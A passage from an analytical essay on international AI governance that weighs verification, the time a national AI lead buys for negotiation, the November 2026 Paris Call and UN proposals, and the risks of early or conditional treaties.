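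Verification lowers the threshold in all three cases. It should also raise q, since a rival that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to cheat. This strengthens the case for setting up verification early, because a precise warning is more likely to lead to restraint if a way to check compliance already exists.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about severe shocks. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a great enough threat can produce quick cooperation, even between rivals. But in those cases, governments already understood the weapons or attacks they were trying to avoid. A government seeing a powerful AI system for the first time may be as impressed by its uses as by its dangers.

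### How much time a national lead buys

If the leading country paused alone, it would have some time to negotiate before a rival overtook it. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. The rival would thus take 12 months to make the progress that took the leader four to eight, which is one-third to two-thirds of the leader's speed. The leader could slow to that speed and keep its lead, provided the rival did not speed up.

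A year is too short to negotiate most treaties from the beginning. Of the agreements in the first table, only the Montreal Protocol took less than a year of formal talks, and it took another 15 months to enter into force. A year might be enough to finish an agreement that states had already drafted, as the test ban negotiators did in 1963.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland would use that lead to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

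One deal Lifland has in mind is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the group's *AI 2040*, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

Some evidence suggests that the lead is within the estimated range. A commenter in the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) compares models using a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, reached a level that a US model had first exceeded six months earlier. This evidence is thin because the comparison covers only two public models and no unreleased ones.

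The lead in months may also be the wrong measure. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real US advantage is its AI computing power, which is about nine times China's. As AI does more of the research, more computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments, so the United States could slow down without losing much overall speed. Parrack also considers how this could fail, for example if export controls broke down or if China pooled its computing power and US companies did not. If Parrack is right, the United States has more time to negotiate than the AI Futures Project thinks and can wait for somewhat better evidence before it starts.

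### The calls of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Macron. They committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, according to the full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They also agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings.

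Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They also promised to have ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers, which could become the start of one of Baker's six layers.

The part most relevant to early warning is the signers' wish to share news of serious incidents and of "precursor signals" of serious harm. Sharing could turn one company's precise warning into an earlier warning for everyone else, but the signers agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing would help.

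The Dutch government's page lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call, including the United Kingdom, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as weak, and it contains no shared limits on risk.

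Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and urged states to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports a suggested starting point of agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

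The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common ways to evaluate and verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wants to build on two existing UN bodies: a dialogue in which every country has a voice and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence.

A year would be very fast for a binding treaty but is realistic for a modest framework. The Paris Call resembles the Vienna Convention in its focus on cooperation and information, but the Vienna Convention was stronger. It was legally binding, and both the United States and the Soviet Union signed it on the first day. An AI framework without the United States and China could still improve testing and reporting, but it could not assure either country that the other had slowed down.

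### Why an early agreement might be empty or harmful

States agree most easily on how to respond to a vague danger when they promise very little. They may then cite the agreement when asked to do more. The Paris Call qualifies its evaluations with "where appropriate", which gives critics some reason to expect this.

An agreement without verification can do harm. In the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, states renounced an entire class of weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The United States had already decided to end its own programme, so the treaty did not cause it to disarm, but the Soviet promise gave other countries unjustified reassurance. An early AI treaty without verification could slow the states that complied while another continued in secret.

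Negotiators may also write the wrong limit into the text. Ansari points out that the EU's AI Act uses a fixed amount of training computation to identify the riskiest models, while the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would have grown about 80-fold during talks as long as those for the Vienna Convention. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem by letting developers reach a dangerous capability with less computation than the limit allows. A national parliament can correct such a limit, but changing a treaty may require every member to ratify the new text.

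Verification can do harm if it exposes trade secrets or gives a few governments control over everyone's computing. Baker and colleagues recommend checking only very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Smaller countries have a related worry. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A treaty that froze the present distribution of chips would make that harder.

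These objections apply most strongly to an early treaty with fixed limits on AI development, and much less to shared tests, incident reports, chip registries and trained inspectors, which states would need under almost any later agreement. Governments could also copy the Montreal Protocol's rule that lets a majority of members tighten limits without new ratification, though the United States and China are unlikely to let other states outvote them on a technology with military uses.

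States could also agree on a strong response now but start it only after a precise warning. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty of this kind. States would pause AI development once AI safety institutes decided that its risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable (Existential Risk Observatory, *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out*). They would do most of the negotiating while the pause still seemed hypothetical and was therefore easier to promise.

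The trigger for a pause would be the hardest part of a treaty to agree on. Many safety institutes are government bodies, and a government that expected to win the race would have a reason to influence its own institute's judgement. States could give the decision to a joint panel instead, but before a warning arrived they would have to choose the panel's members, give it access to secret models and decide how many votes a decision needs. If they left those questions open, they would only begin arguing over whether to pause once the warning came, even with a treaty in place.
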